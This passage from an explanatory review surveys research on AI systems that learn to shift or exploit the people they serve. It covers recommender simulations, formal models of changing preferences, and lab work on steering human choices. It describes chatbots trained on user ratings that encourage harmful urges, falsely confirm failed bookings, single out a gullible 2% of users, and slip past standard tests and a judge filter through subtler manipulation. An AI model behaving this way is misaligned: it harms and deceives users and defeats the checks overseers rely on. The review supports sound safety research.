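Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, with loyal types more likely to appear, and a small neural network predicts what this user will click and picks an article for the top position. Then the user changes:

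loyalty ← loyalty + 0.03 × interest in the top article

interest in its topic ← interest + 0.003

after which the program rescales the user's interests.

With or without population-based training, the audience usually collapsed into a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the audience faster and shifted users' interests further. Part of this effect could come from accuracy alone, since an accurate recommender keeps showing people their favourite topic, so the researchers compared recommenders that were equally accurate. Recommenders from population-based training caused more shift than ordinary ones when accuracy was above 60%, but less when accuracy was low. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong recommenders can learn to respond to the incentive to change users.

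The simulated users change because the programmers designed them to, and the pattern held only when the users' loyalty changed faster than their interests. The experiment is good evidence that a choice of training method can increase the pressure on users, but it doesn't show how much real readers yield to that pressure.

Context swapping did not work in the news service. The copies start with identical users but diverge, so a learner that moves to a new copy encounters users whom other learners have already changed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the simulation and found that swapping could backfire. It slowed learning at first, which limited the drift in users' interests, but eventually made the recommenders more accurate and the drift larger.

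### When the person's judgment changes too

Krueger and colleagues treat changing the users as a form of cheating. It is less obviously cheating if the users end up pleased with the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this difficulty in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds θ, the person's "cognitive state". Each θ has its own reward function Rθ, and the system's actions can change both θ and the outside world. θ covers anything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including beliefs and moods, so it can change without a change in taste. For example, θ changes when someone reads a crash report and stops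 buying a car seat.

Suppose a viewer likes documentaries. A feed can keep serving them, or it can show one mixed batch of documentaries and celebrity gossip, which gives the viewer new tastes, and then serve gossip. The viewer's two sets of tastes value each kind of content as follows:

| | By the original tastes | By the new tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 5 | 3 |
| Mixed batch | 2 | 6 |
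| Gossip | 1 | 8 |

The feed's reward at each step depends on the viewer's tastes at that moment. Serving the viewer's present taste for documentaries earns 5 a step. Using the mixed batch to shift that taste earns only 2 on the first step but 8 on every step after that. Over one step, staying with documentaries wins by 5 to 2. Over two steps the plans tie at 10, and over three the shift wins by 18 to 15. Every further step adds 3 to its lead.

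The shift is worth 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 over three steps when judged by the original tastes, while staying is worth 15. When judged by the new tastes, the shift is worth 6 + 8 + 8 = 22 and staying is worth 9. No plan is best by both standards, and Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous.

They prove that the incentive to influence people is fairly general. Their result covers settings with two possible reward functions, predictable effects and an irreversible change from one function to the other. In these settings, maximising reward as the person experiences it will favour influence over any sufficiently long horizon if the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it. In the example, these averages are 8 and 5, and a horizon of three steps is long enough.

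Treating the viewer's tastes as one more fact about the world doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to decide which tastes to use when scoring each step. The natural choice is the viewer's tastes at that moment, and that choice produced the 18.

### Eight ways to decide whose judgment counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an aligned system should maximise. Here is what each would do with the viewer over three steps, assuming that the viewer's tastes would stay the same without the feed and counting documentaries as "doing nothing":

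| Notion | How it scores a plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the tastes of that moment | Shift, 18 to 15 |
| Final reward | Every step by the tastes at the end | Shift, 22 to 15 |
| Initial reward | Every step by the tastes at the start | Stay, 15 to 4 |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the tastes the viewer would have had without the system | Stay, 15 to 4 |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only for plans that leave tastes to develop as they would have anyway | Stay, the only plan allowed |
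| Myopic reward | The current step alone, by current tastes | Stay, 5 to 2 |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of tastes that someone has picked as correct | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Allows only plans that every reachable set of tastes rates at least as high as doing nothing | Stay, since the original tastes reject the shift |

A recommender that uses reinforcement learning on clicks roughly maximises real-time reward. This can favour changing a person in a way they oppose both before and after the change. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person initially rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, they rate these at 25 and 20. They would rather be left alone in both cases, but a system that keeps influencing them receives a reward of 20 per step instead of 5, because they give higher ratings once influenced.

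Final reward is even more permissive. In the viewer's case, it favours the shift even over a single step, because the changed viewer values the mixed batch at 6 in retrospect. Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF close to this notion, since raters compare answers after reading them, when they may already have been flattered or misled.

Scoring everything by the viewer's initial tastes has two problems, even though it seems to remove any reason to change them. The first is lock-in. If the viewer had arrived with a taste for gossip, the feed would serve gossip indefinitely and try to restore the taste if it faded. Retraining on fresh preferences may not help, because a locked-in person will keep asking for the same thing. The second problem is that people's initial wishes can include becoming someone different. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek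 Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life if he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he rates every day at −10.

Natural shifts reward avoids some lock-in because it follows the changes a person would have gone through anyway. It still pushes Derek into poetry, since he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. It also doesn't reward helping people develop in ways they wouldn't have managed alone. Privileged reward also pushes Derek into poetry if someone picks his ambition as the correct standard, and it requires someone with the authority to pick.

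The constrained version would leave Derek alone, but it would also leave nearly everyone else alone, because inaction is the only policy it allows in most of the paper's examples. Myopic reward gives a sensible result for the documentary viewer, but it also favors clickbait, which earns more now and reduces trust later.

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability", meaning that no reachable version of the person would rate the policy below inaction. This permits some influence. If someone is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, all their possible selves might agree that either career would leave them better off, so an assistant may encourage one of them. But one dissenting self is enough to rule a policy out. If the "gossip" in the viewer's example were an exercise class, with the same numbers, many people would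 want the app to go ahead, and ParetoUD would still rule it out. In the paper's example of an AI trainer that could nudge a tired person into becoming energetic, ParetoUD selects inaction.

I think the paper's most important point is that the right answer can change while the numbers stay the same, which counts against any purely mathematical fix.

 

Carroll and colleagues caution that their examples, all tiny invented cases, show that a notion can fail but not how often it would. They also assume the designer has perfect knowledge of the person's possible reward functions, so better measurement of preferences would not remove the failures.

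### How retraining undoes a short horizon

If long horizons reward influence, shortening them may reduce that influence, but can also encourage the kind whose harms appear only later, such as clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

A longer planning horizon may make influencing people either more or less rewarding for a system. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is impossible with a horizon of one step. It earns less reward than not influencing the person when the horizon is two to five steps, more at six to fifteen, and less again from sixteen onwards, because the reward from the changed person gradually declines. A designer who shortens the horizon to prevent addiction may bring back clickbait.

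It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. Many recommenders choose one item at a time, which looks myopic, but they choose the item with the highest predicted value of a longer-term measure, such as watch time over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues prove that repeatedly deploying such a system and retraining it on the resulting data makes it converge on the same policy as reinforcement learning over the full session, provided its predictions are accurate enough.

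Suppose the documentary viewer's feed picks whatever its model predicts will give the highest total over a three-step session. At first it serves documentaries to almost everyone, apart from an occasional random choice.

1. In the first round of data, sessions that open with the mixed batch go badly. The viewer's tastes change, but the feed goes back to documentaries, so the total is 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, against 15 for an ordinary session. The data also show that viewers with the new tastes respond much better to gossip, at 8 a step. After retraining, the feed serves gossip to those viewers.
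2. In the second round, sessions that happen to open with the mixed batch total 2 + 8 + 8 = 18. After the next retraining, the feed opens with the mixed batch on purpose.

Each round of retraining carried information about later rewards back to an earlier choice, even though the feed never planned ahead. This worked as long as the model could infer a viewer's tastes from their history.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a recommender is the longest one in any measure it optimises. They add that real predictions are noisy, audiences change for other reasons, and platforms filter and reorder the results, so nobody knows how close real systems come to this limit. A feed that predicts only the next click is safer from this process, though Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning runs show that even immediate rewards can sometimes reflect what happened earlier.

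### Ignoring rewards that pass through the person

Farquhar and colleagues remove one source of reward without changing the horizon. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to harm on purpose and we find it hard to say what we want from it. A person's political beliefs are an example. The researchers aim for a system that gains nothing by changing the delicate part.

They work with causal influence diagrams, which draw arrows from causes to effects. A system has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. A feed's choice of video affects tastes, and tastes affect clicks, so the incentive exists. A path-specific objective cuts this chain when it scores an action. Write Z for the person's tastes, a for the action under consideration and ā for a default action. Ordinary training scores

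U(a, Zₐ)

the reward from a, given the tastes that a produces. The path-specific objective scores

U(a, Z_ā)

the reward from a, given the tastes the person would have had under the default. With documentaries as the default, the shift to gossip scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 instead of 18, and the feed stays with documentaries.

The system can still respond to changes that it has no incentive to cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot fetching ice cream while a person blocks the short path. The robot gets a reward of 1 for walking round, or 10 for pushing the person into a river and taking the short path. Under the path-specific objective, it walks round, but it takes the short path if the person ends up in the river by accident. Similarly, the feed could serve gossip if the viewer picked up a taste for it from friends.

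Z_ā is hard to estimate. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally cannot measure the score, because that would require a viewer who has watched the gossip but has the tastes of someone who hasn't. Designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how tastes usually develop, or holding tastes at their starting values.

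They tried all three in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, over 100 runs. Each reduced the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. They applied the correction to the score that population-based training uses to select learners, since the incentive had come from that selection. By the same logic, a company that corrected its training reward but still chose between versions by how well they retained users would leave the incentive in place.

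Users' interests still drifted. In this simulation people grow fonder of whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat, and accurate ones changed them more. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate part to be "stable", meaning that actions not chosen to change it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable because people are influenced by many different sources, but stability is hard to prove.

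Carroll and colleagues classify this approach under natural shifts reward, which means it also pushes Derek into poetry. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because they define an incentive for influence differently. For Carroll and colleagues, one exists whenever every optimal policy changes the person, even as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues count only changes that serve as a means to reward. On their definition, the assistant makes Derek a poet only as a side effect, just as the satnav weakens its owner's memory.

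### A budget for influence

A limit on the size of the change would cover side effects as well. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose one as part of a wider framework. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for an educational system, a human tutor. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the system must satisfy

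Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B  and  Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

where B is a total budget and δ a limit for each step.

If the viewer's original tastes are at 0 and the new ones at 1, with the original tastes as the baseline, any δ below 1 rules out the full shift, however much reward it would bring. A smaller change that lasts also keeps using up the budget. A permanent move of 0.1 uses 1 unit in ten steps and 10 in a hundred, so a fixed budget eventually forbids it, even if the change is a love of reading that the person is glad to have.

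Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits how far the person may be from the baseline, so the formula treats a sudden jump and a slow drift to the same place alike. The formula also compares averages, so a system that was equally likely to push someone towards either political extreme could appear to have no influence.

Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch, without experiments. They leave open the baseline, the measure of distance and the size of the budget, which together determine most of what the rule would permit. They acknowledge that a baseline without intervention suits preventing manipulation but works poorly where someone's existing path involves addiction or violence. Other researchers have used simulated users to try a related idea, which is to penalise a recommender for the shifts it is predicted to cause.

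### When the reward comes from a rater

Human feedback raises the same problem more directly, because the reward comes from the person's judgment. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system that learns from feedback could improve its score by making people easier to satisfy. For example, a rater who reads an assistant's confident summaries for weeks might gradually stop checking them against the sources. The assistant's ratings would then rise even though its summaries had stayed the same.

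Armstrong and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn their reward function while they act. As Farquhar and colleagues describe the proposal, the agent's actions must not be able to influence how it learns the reward. One way to do this is to base the reward on what would have happened if the agent had not acted. The summaries would then get the ratings the rater would have given without those weeks of exposure. A company might approximate this by collecting ratings from people who have never used the assistant.

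This rule protects against raters becoming careless, but it also discards what they have learned. After a month, a rater may know that the assistant invents references, which a newcomer may not know. The rule excludes both kinds of change because the agent's actions cause both. To keep only the learning, someone would have to decide which changes in judgment are improvements, and the same question arises for Carroll and colleagues' eight notions.

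Farquhar and colleagues also discuss decoupled approval, a method from Uesato and colleagues (2020) in which the feedback concerns a different action from the one the agent carried out. If a robot's action distorts the feedback, the distortion affects the score of a different action, so the robot gains less from causing it. The method is harder to apply to written answers, because a rater has to read an answer to judge it, and reading it is how the answer would influence them.

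## Training runs with simulated users

Theory can show that training would reward a system for changing people, but not whether the system would learn to do this in an ordinary training run. Researchers have tested this on simulated users, programs that stand in for people during training or testing. Krueger and colleagues' news service is a small example. A researcher can read a simulated user's preferences directly and restart the same user with a different recommender, neither of which is possible with a real person.

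### Forecasting how a feed will change tastes

A platform normally has to release a new recommender to find out how it would change users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes forecasting the change from logs of past interactions. These logs record what a recommender offered and what each user chose, but not what the user liked, so the first step is to infer preferences from choices.

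Write u for a user's preferences and x for an item, each as a list of numbers, so that the product u·x is high when the item suits the user. The method assumes that a user picks item x from a selection with probability proportional to

(share of x in the selection) × e^(β u·x)

where β sets how predictable the user is. At β = 0 the user picks at random, and at a high β the user nearly always takes the most suitable item.

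Carroll and colleagues then train a neural network on the logs. The network estimates what a user will like next from the user's history, and the formula turns this estimate into a prediction of the next choice. Training compares the predictions with users' actual choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers get a selection from it, draw a simulated choice from the network's prediction, add both to the history, and repeat.

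The researchers trained the network on 7,500 ten-step histories from simulated users. On new histories, its guesses were almost as good as those of a calculation that used the exact rules for how the users' tastes changed. This held even when the researchers gave the network a somewhat inaccurate choice formula. The network also forecast fairly well how tastes would drift under random recommendations, which were not in its training data. Real logs would be a harder test, because nobody knows the right choice formula for real people and a platform can't observe their preferences, so it can check the guesses only against clicks.

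The simulated users follow a rule adapted from an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient to have. Someone who expects a feed full of football does better by coming to like football, as long as this doesn't spoil too much of what they enjoy now. Preferences are points on a circle, and the users start near 130 degrees. The researchers made users' choices more predictable when their preferences are around 80 degrees, and much more predictable around 270. A recommender can get more engagement from predictable users, so it gains by moving users' preferences to those regions.

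A recommender trained by reinforcement learning over a long horizon moved simulated users away from their initial preferences and made their preferences cluster in one region. A myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but much less. Its training ignores later rewards, so the change it caused was a side effect of serving users at each moment. Only the additional change under the long horizon looks like shaping.

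### What a penalty for changing people costs

Carroll and colleagues list two preference changes that they trust, which they call "safe shifts", and treat distance from these as a warning, instead of trying to define a bad change. One safe shift is no change. The other is how a user's preferences would change with a recommender that shows random selections, a rough substitute for having no recommender.

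They score every item a user chooses in three ways: by the user's current preferences, by the initial ones, and by those the user would have had under random selections. Ordinary training maximises the first score, and penalised training maximises the sum of all three. The average totals were:

| Scored by | Myopic | Long horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
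| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random selections | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but the items users ended up choosing had no value according to their initial preferences. The penalty fixed this but cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, below what the myopic recommender got without any penalty. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but it is about 30%, which a company that depends on engagement might consider substantial.

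The penalised recommender's high sum is weak evidence that the penalty made users better off, because the penalty trains the recommender to raise that sum. The penalty also applies to welcome changes that nobody thought to list as safe.

These totals come from runs that used the users' true rules of change. A platform would have to train and evaluate its recommender with the learned network instead. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalised recommender still had the higher estimated total, but the network overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total as 7.17, when it was actually 3.36. A platform using these estimates would have picked the safer recommender but underestimated how much the other one changed people.

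### Hardening a user's politics

A recommender can benefit from changing a user's opinions without having an explicit notion of them. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) explains this with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The next click therefore depends on something outside the records, which the articles themselves can change. A learner that tries many sequences of articles can discover that some lead to more clicks later, without representing why.

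Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates a user's opinions through its suggestions as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement. In their simulation of political content, a recommender trained with Q-learning consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations. It then succeeded more reliably by recommending content that matched their new views.

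*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis inspired by this work, traces the mechanism that polarises the simulated users to a 2018 study by Bail and colleagues, which found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised. If so, a feed could show right-wing posts to a mildly left-wing user, wait for the user's views to harden, and then show left-wing posts, which the user would now click on more dependably. If the right-wing posts draw few clicks, the feed is giving up clicks at first to change the user and get more clicks later.

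This is the clearest case of shaping among the recommender simulations, but the paper uses "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. In its model, a person who reads more partisan articles would look the same as one who has become more partisan.

### When liking grows by itself

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume instead that people come to like what they already like somewhat. Their work consists of proofs, with no training run, but it shows how much depends on the rule that a simulator's authors choose. Write p for a viewer's taste and q for a video, both as arrows of length 1. The viewer's liking for the video is p·q, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for indifference and negative for dislike. After each viewing,

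p ← p + η (p·q) q

and the model rescales p to length 1. The number η sets how strongly one viewing affects the viewer. If the viewer likes the video, their taste moves towards it, and if they dislike it, their taste moves away.

Suppose η is 0.1 and a feed repeatedly shows the same video to someone whose liking for it starts at 0.17. Each viewing multiplies the part of p along q by 1.1 and leaves the rest unchanged before the rescaling. The viewer's liking rises to about 0.41 after ten viewings, 0.76 after twenty and 0.95 after thirty.

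The feed therefore needs little information about the viewer. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if it picks any video the viewer likes even slightly and keeps showing it, the total shortfall from a perfect match stays below a fixed amount however long the feed runs. Finding such a video takes only a short trial period. A platform that saw ratings climb from 0.17 to 0.95 might conclude that its recommender had learned the viewer's taste, when the ratings rose because the viewer's taste had shifted toward the recommended video.

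This feed changes people and gets more reward as a result, but it is not necessarily shaping them. A myopic recommender that always shows the best-liked video would make the same choices if tastes never changed, so it fails the retraining test just as the satnav does. It also gives up no early reward. Under this rule, any competent feed would produce lasting changes in taste and rising engagement, so finding both would not show that a system had learned to steer anyone.

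The changes could still be unwelcome. If each viewer's taste converges on the nearest available video, people who began with slightly different tastes end up with identical ones, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". They suggest keeping each viewer's taste close to where it started instead. Always showing the closest video fails because the viewer's taste still drifts towards it, but a random mixture can work. For example, if a viewer's taste lies midway between two videos, showing each half the time makes their pulls cancel on average. The proof requires that viewers become less sensitive to recommendations over time, and that the platform knows their initial tastes and has a wide enough range of videos. The objection about lock-in applies to this goal, since it would preserve a taste that the viewer wants to lose.

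### A chatbot trained on thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report the most detailed experiment on assistants in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training, and trained it further with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which don't provide the paired comparisons that standard RLHF needs.

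Each round of training had four steps:

1. The current model talked to simulated users. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written about 128,000 opening situations for these conversations.
2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10. This was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, except in the advice conversations, where the researchers used GPT-4o-mini because Llama was not realistic enough.
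3. The program treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. KTO made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely, and the next round began with the updated model.

There were four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What earns a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
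| Therapy: a user feels a strong urge to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing | Supporting the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Politics: a user asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |
| Booking: a user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip |
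| Advice: an undecided user asks whether to try something risky, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the dangers, so that the user is more likely to try it |

Before training, the model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations and the political ones, where it already agreed with users a lot. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wonders about taking medicines from work to sell. The trained model praises the plan and suggests how to do it unnoticed.

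This result is striking because KTO has no special means of searching for manipulation. It only reinforces whatever the model happens to write, and the model's earlier safety training worked against the highest-scoring answers. The researchers found the same pattern in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and in preliminary runs with a simpler training method. Harmful behavior also carried over between settings, with a model trained only on the advice conversations consistently lying about bookings.

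### Exploiting users or changing them

Williams and colleagues call this behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering". They think "tampering" fits deeper and more lasting changes, such as those to a user's preferences or values, while their model mostly exploited flaws in how users already gave feedback.

This description fits three of the four settings. The therapy users already want approval for their urge when the conversation begins, and the political users already like agreement. In the booking conversations, the user can't see the error and would be just as easy to deceive the next day. The model gains from these weaknesses without having to change them, though its advice could do a real person lasting harm.

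The advice conversations come closer to shaping. The model's first reply affects whether the user tries the risky activity, and the simulation adds the user's decision to the conversation. A user who goes ahead has a good experience and tends to rate the next reply higher. Training rewards the model for the ratings of both replies, so the model can increase its total reward by changing what the user does between them. But the change lasts only one turn, and the user's tastes and judgment stay the same.

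This setting is also the least believable. Williams and colleagues call it unrealistic because harmful choices reliably lead to higher ratings afterwards, and they say the same of a booking tool that always fails. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, without estimating how often it would. They add that a model might learn to identify users who really would enjoy a risky choice at first.

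In the experiment, each opening situation was used only once and the conversation ended after one or two scored replies, so users had no time to become dependent on the model, get worse at checking its answers or acquire new tastes. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and didn't produce much more harmful behaviour than a horizon of one or two. They attribute this to the training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. For now, the experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can learn to find users' weaknesses through training, but it provides no evidence that training leads a chatbot to put effort into changing users over weeks.

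### Finding the 2% who reward bad advice

At first, all the simulated therapy users rewarded the model for encouraging their urges. Real users would vary, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model received notes describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users did not reward harmful encouragement, and their notes described them as independent.

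Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving appropriate advice to the vast majority. In one example, the same model gave opposite responses to two nearly identical messages, depending on the character traits in the notes.

The word "gullible" might tell the model which users to target, so the researchers tried other signals with half the users gameable. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility, possibly because a warning that someone is gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful. In another version, users from both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to use their next reply to tell them apart. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those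 with the others. When the model misjudged users, it also gave bad advice to some who would never have rewarded it.

The problem is hard to detect because the models target particular users, so a test finds the behaviour only if it includes the kind of user who triggers it. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on their trained models, the scores often barely changed, even for models trained on gameable users alone. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

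The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before replying. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and rarely gave an openly harmful motive. This could suggest an intention to manipulate, but Williams and colleagues point out that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. They think training may have distorted the reasoning to fit behaviour it had already rewarded, much as people find reasons for what they want to do.

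### Why safety data and filtering only partly helped

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using public collections of good and bad answers. This had little effect on the harmful therapy advice, even when safety data made up 75% of the training material. But it improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have believed it worked.

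The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Before each update, it screened the conversations and removed any it classified as harmful, regardless of the user's rating. The researchers compared four versions of this filter, which used a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, or the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

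It failed for two reasons. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge caught most of the obvious harm, but enough borderline cases passed for the model to learn the behaviour from them. In the booking and advice conversations, the judge missed subtler manipulation, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the booking tool and that hiding an error counted as deception.

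With the filter in place, the booking model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It learned instead to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Users may never suspect this, whereas they eventually discover a false confirmation when they have no ticket. As with the broken commands of Cursor's coding assistant, discarding part of the data changed which behaviour was rewarded.

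### The simulator decides who can change

In all these studies, the researchers decided in advance whether and how a user could change. Carroll and colleagues say they designed their environment so that a reinforcement learning system would act on its incentive to manipulate. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that told a language model which users would reward bad advice. Sparr rewarded some recommenders directly for changing users' politics, but stated that the thesis was not meant to prove that this happens now or is even possible with current methods.

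A small change to Dean and Morgenstern's formula shows how much these decisions matter. If η is 0, the feed has no effect on taste. If η is −0.1, viewers get bored. A viewer's liking for a video falls from 0.95 to about 0.13 after thirty viewings, and a repetitive feed drives its audience away. Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge that boredom works in the opposite direction from their rule and cite evidence that users tire of very similar recommendations. Real people probably respond in both ways, depending on the person and the video.

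These runs therefore show what a model can learn when users give it an opportunity to manipulate them, but not how often real people do so. They are still informative about the models, because it was not obvious beforehand that a safety-trained model would learn to flatter a small minority of users but not the others, or that training with a filter against lying would produce manipulation that was harder to detect.

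Williams and colleagues argue that their conclusions don't depend much on realism, because a small minority of users was enough in the 2% run. I find this persuasive about the number of users needed, but less so about the feedback. Their program obtained a rating for every reply, so training received a clear and consistent signal about which users reward what. They did this because language models were very bad at giving the occasional thumbs up or down that real users give. Real users may also press a button for unrelated reasons or change their minds. A vulnerable 2% who rarely rate anything would be much harder to find through training, though a company with hundreds of millions of users would also have far more data.

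## Laboratory experiments in which machines steer human choices

Simulated users change however their programmers decide. Laboratory experiments use real people, but in much simpler tasks. In most of the experiments below, a person makes a choice, a machine selects the feedback, and the person learns from it over a few minutes.

### Two options and fifty rewards

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a contest in steering people's choices. A participant picks one of two options 100 times. After each pick, the participant learns whether it paid a reward, but not whether the other option would have paid. Contestants decide which picks will pay, and try to make participants choose one option, the target, as often as possible. The rules require exactly 25 rewards on each option, because otherwise contestants could reward the target every time and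 the other option never.

A designer can steer people even when both options have the same total rewards, because people only see the rewards they collect. Suppose each option has 25 rewards over 100 picks, and someone picks the target 70 times. If the rewards fall at random, this person will collect about 17.5 from the target and 7.5 from the other option. Each option then pays on a quarter of the picks, so neither looks better. If the designer instead places the other option's rewards only at moments when the person has a 10% chance of picking it, the person collects about 2.5 of them in 30 picks, and that option seems to pay only 8% of the time. The person then has good reason to prefer the target, even though both options still have 25 rewards.

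Nudges, such as making organ donation the default, rely on qualitative psychological principles, an approach that the economist Richard Thaler called choice architecture. Dan and Loewenstein wanted to know whether quantitative models of learning could do better, and they call this choice engineering. They first tried it on a simulated person who learns by Q-learning, keeping an estimate of what each option pays and moving it a little after each pick:

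estimate ← estimate + α × (reward − estimate)

where reward is 1 or 0 and α sets the speed of learning. The simulated person usually picks the option with the higher estimate.

Spacing out the target's rewards can keep its estimate up for longer than giving them all at the start, even if the other option's rewards are all held until the end. Under the formula with α = 0.1, 25 rewarded picks in a row raise the target's estimate from 0 to 0.93, but the first 15 already raise it to 0.79. Another 25 picks without a reward bring it back down to 0.07, and the choice architect has no rewards left to raise it again.

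Dan and Loewenstein's simulations gave these results:

| Reward schedule | Picks of the target |
|---|---|
| Target's rewards first, the other option's last | 55% |
| Fixed in advance, optimised for this learner | 64% |
| Adjusted after every pick by a neural network, optimised for this learner | 70% |
| Fixed in advance, optimised for a different model of learning | 53% |
| Adjusted after every pick, optimised for a different model of learning | 52% |

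An accurate model of the learner helped a lot, but a wrong one did worse than the simple rule about first impressions. So the approach would work on people only with a good enough model of how people learn.

### An agent that practises on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, got such a model from data instead of psychological theory. Their method has three steps:

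1. They train a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of everything that has happened so far, to predict people's next choice. The training data come from people doing the ordinary version of the task, with nobody trying to steer them.
2. They train a second network, the agent, by reinforcement learning to steer the first one. The agent earns a reward whenever the imitation of a person does what the researchers want, and its training counts the total over the whole task.
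3. The agent meets new people. The imitation no longer chooses anything, but it follows each person's choices and passes its running summary to the agent, which decides what happens next.

In the second step, the agent practised shaping on the imitation. Training directly on people would have been too slow, since the agent for the choice task trained for up to 900,000 iterations. The imitation was a tiny network, with at most ten units in its recurrent layer. Its parameters stayed fixed while the agent practised, so all its "learning" took place in the running summary. This method needs only a network fitted to people's behaviour, whereas LOLA needs the other agent's parameters.

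For the task with two options, Dezfouli and colleagues trained the imitation on data from 484 people that Dan and Loewenstein's contest had made public. The agent then played against 157 new participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. These participants chose the target 70% of the time, although both options carried 25 rewards. The imitation had chosen it 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the two groups of participants did. The agent may also have learned to exploit quirks of the imitation that real people don't share.

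To find out how the agent did this, the researchers watched it interact with simulated people. It usually began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the agent assigned rewards to the other option, where they would go unnoticed. It also rewarded the target only some of the time, which saved rewards for later without much effect on the person's choices. If the person chose the other option, the agent rewarded the target more often for a while.

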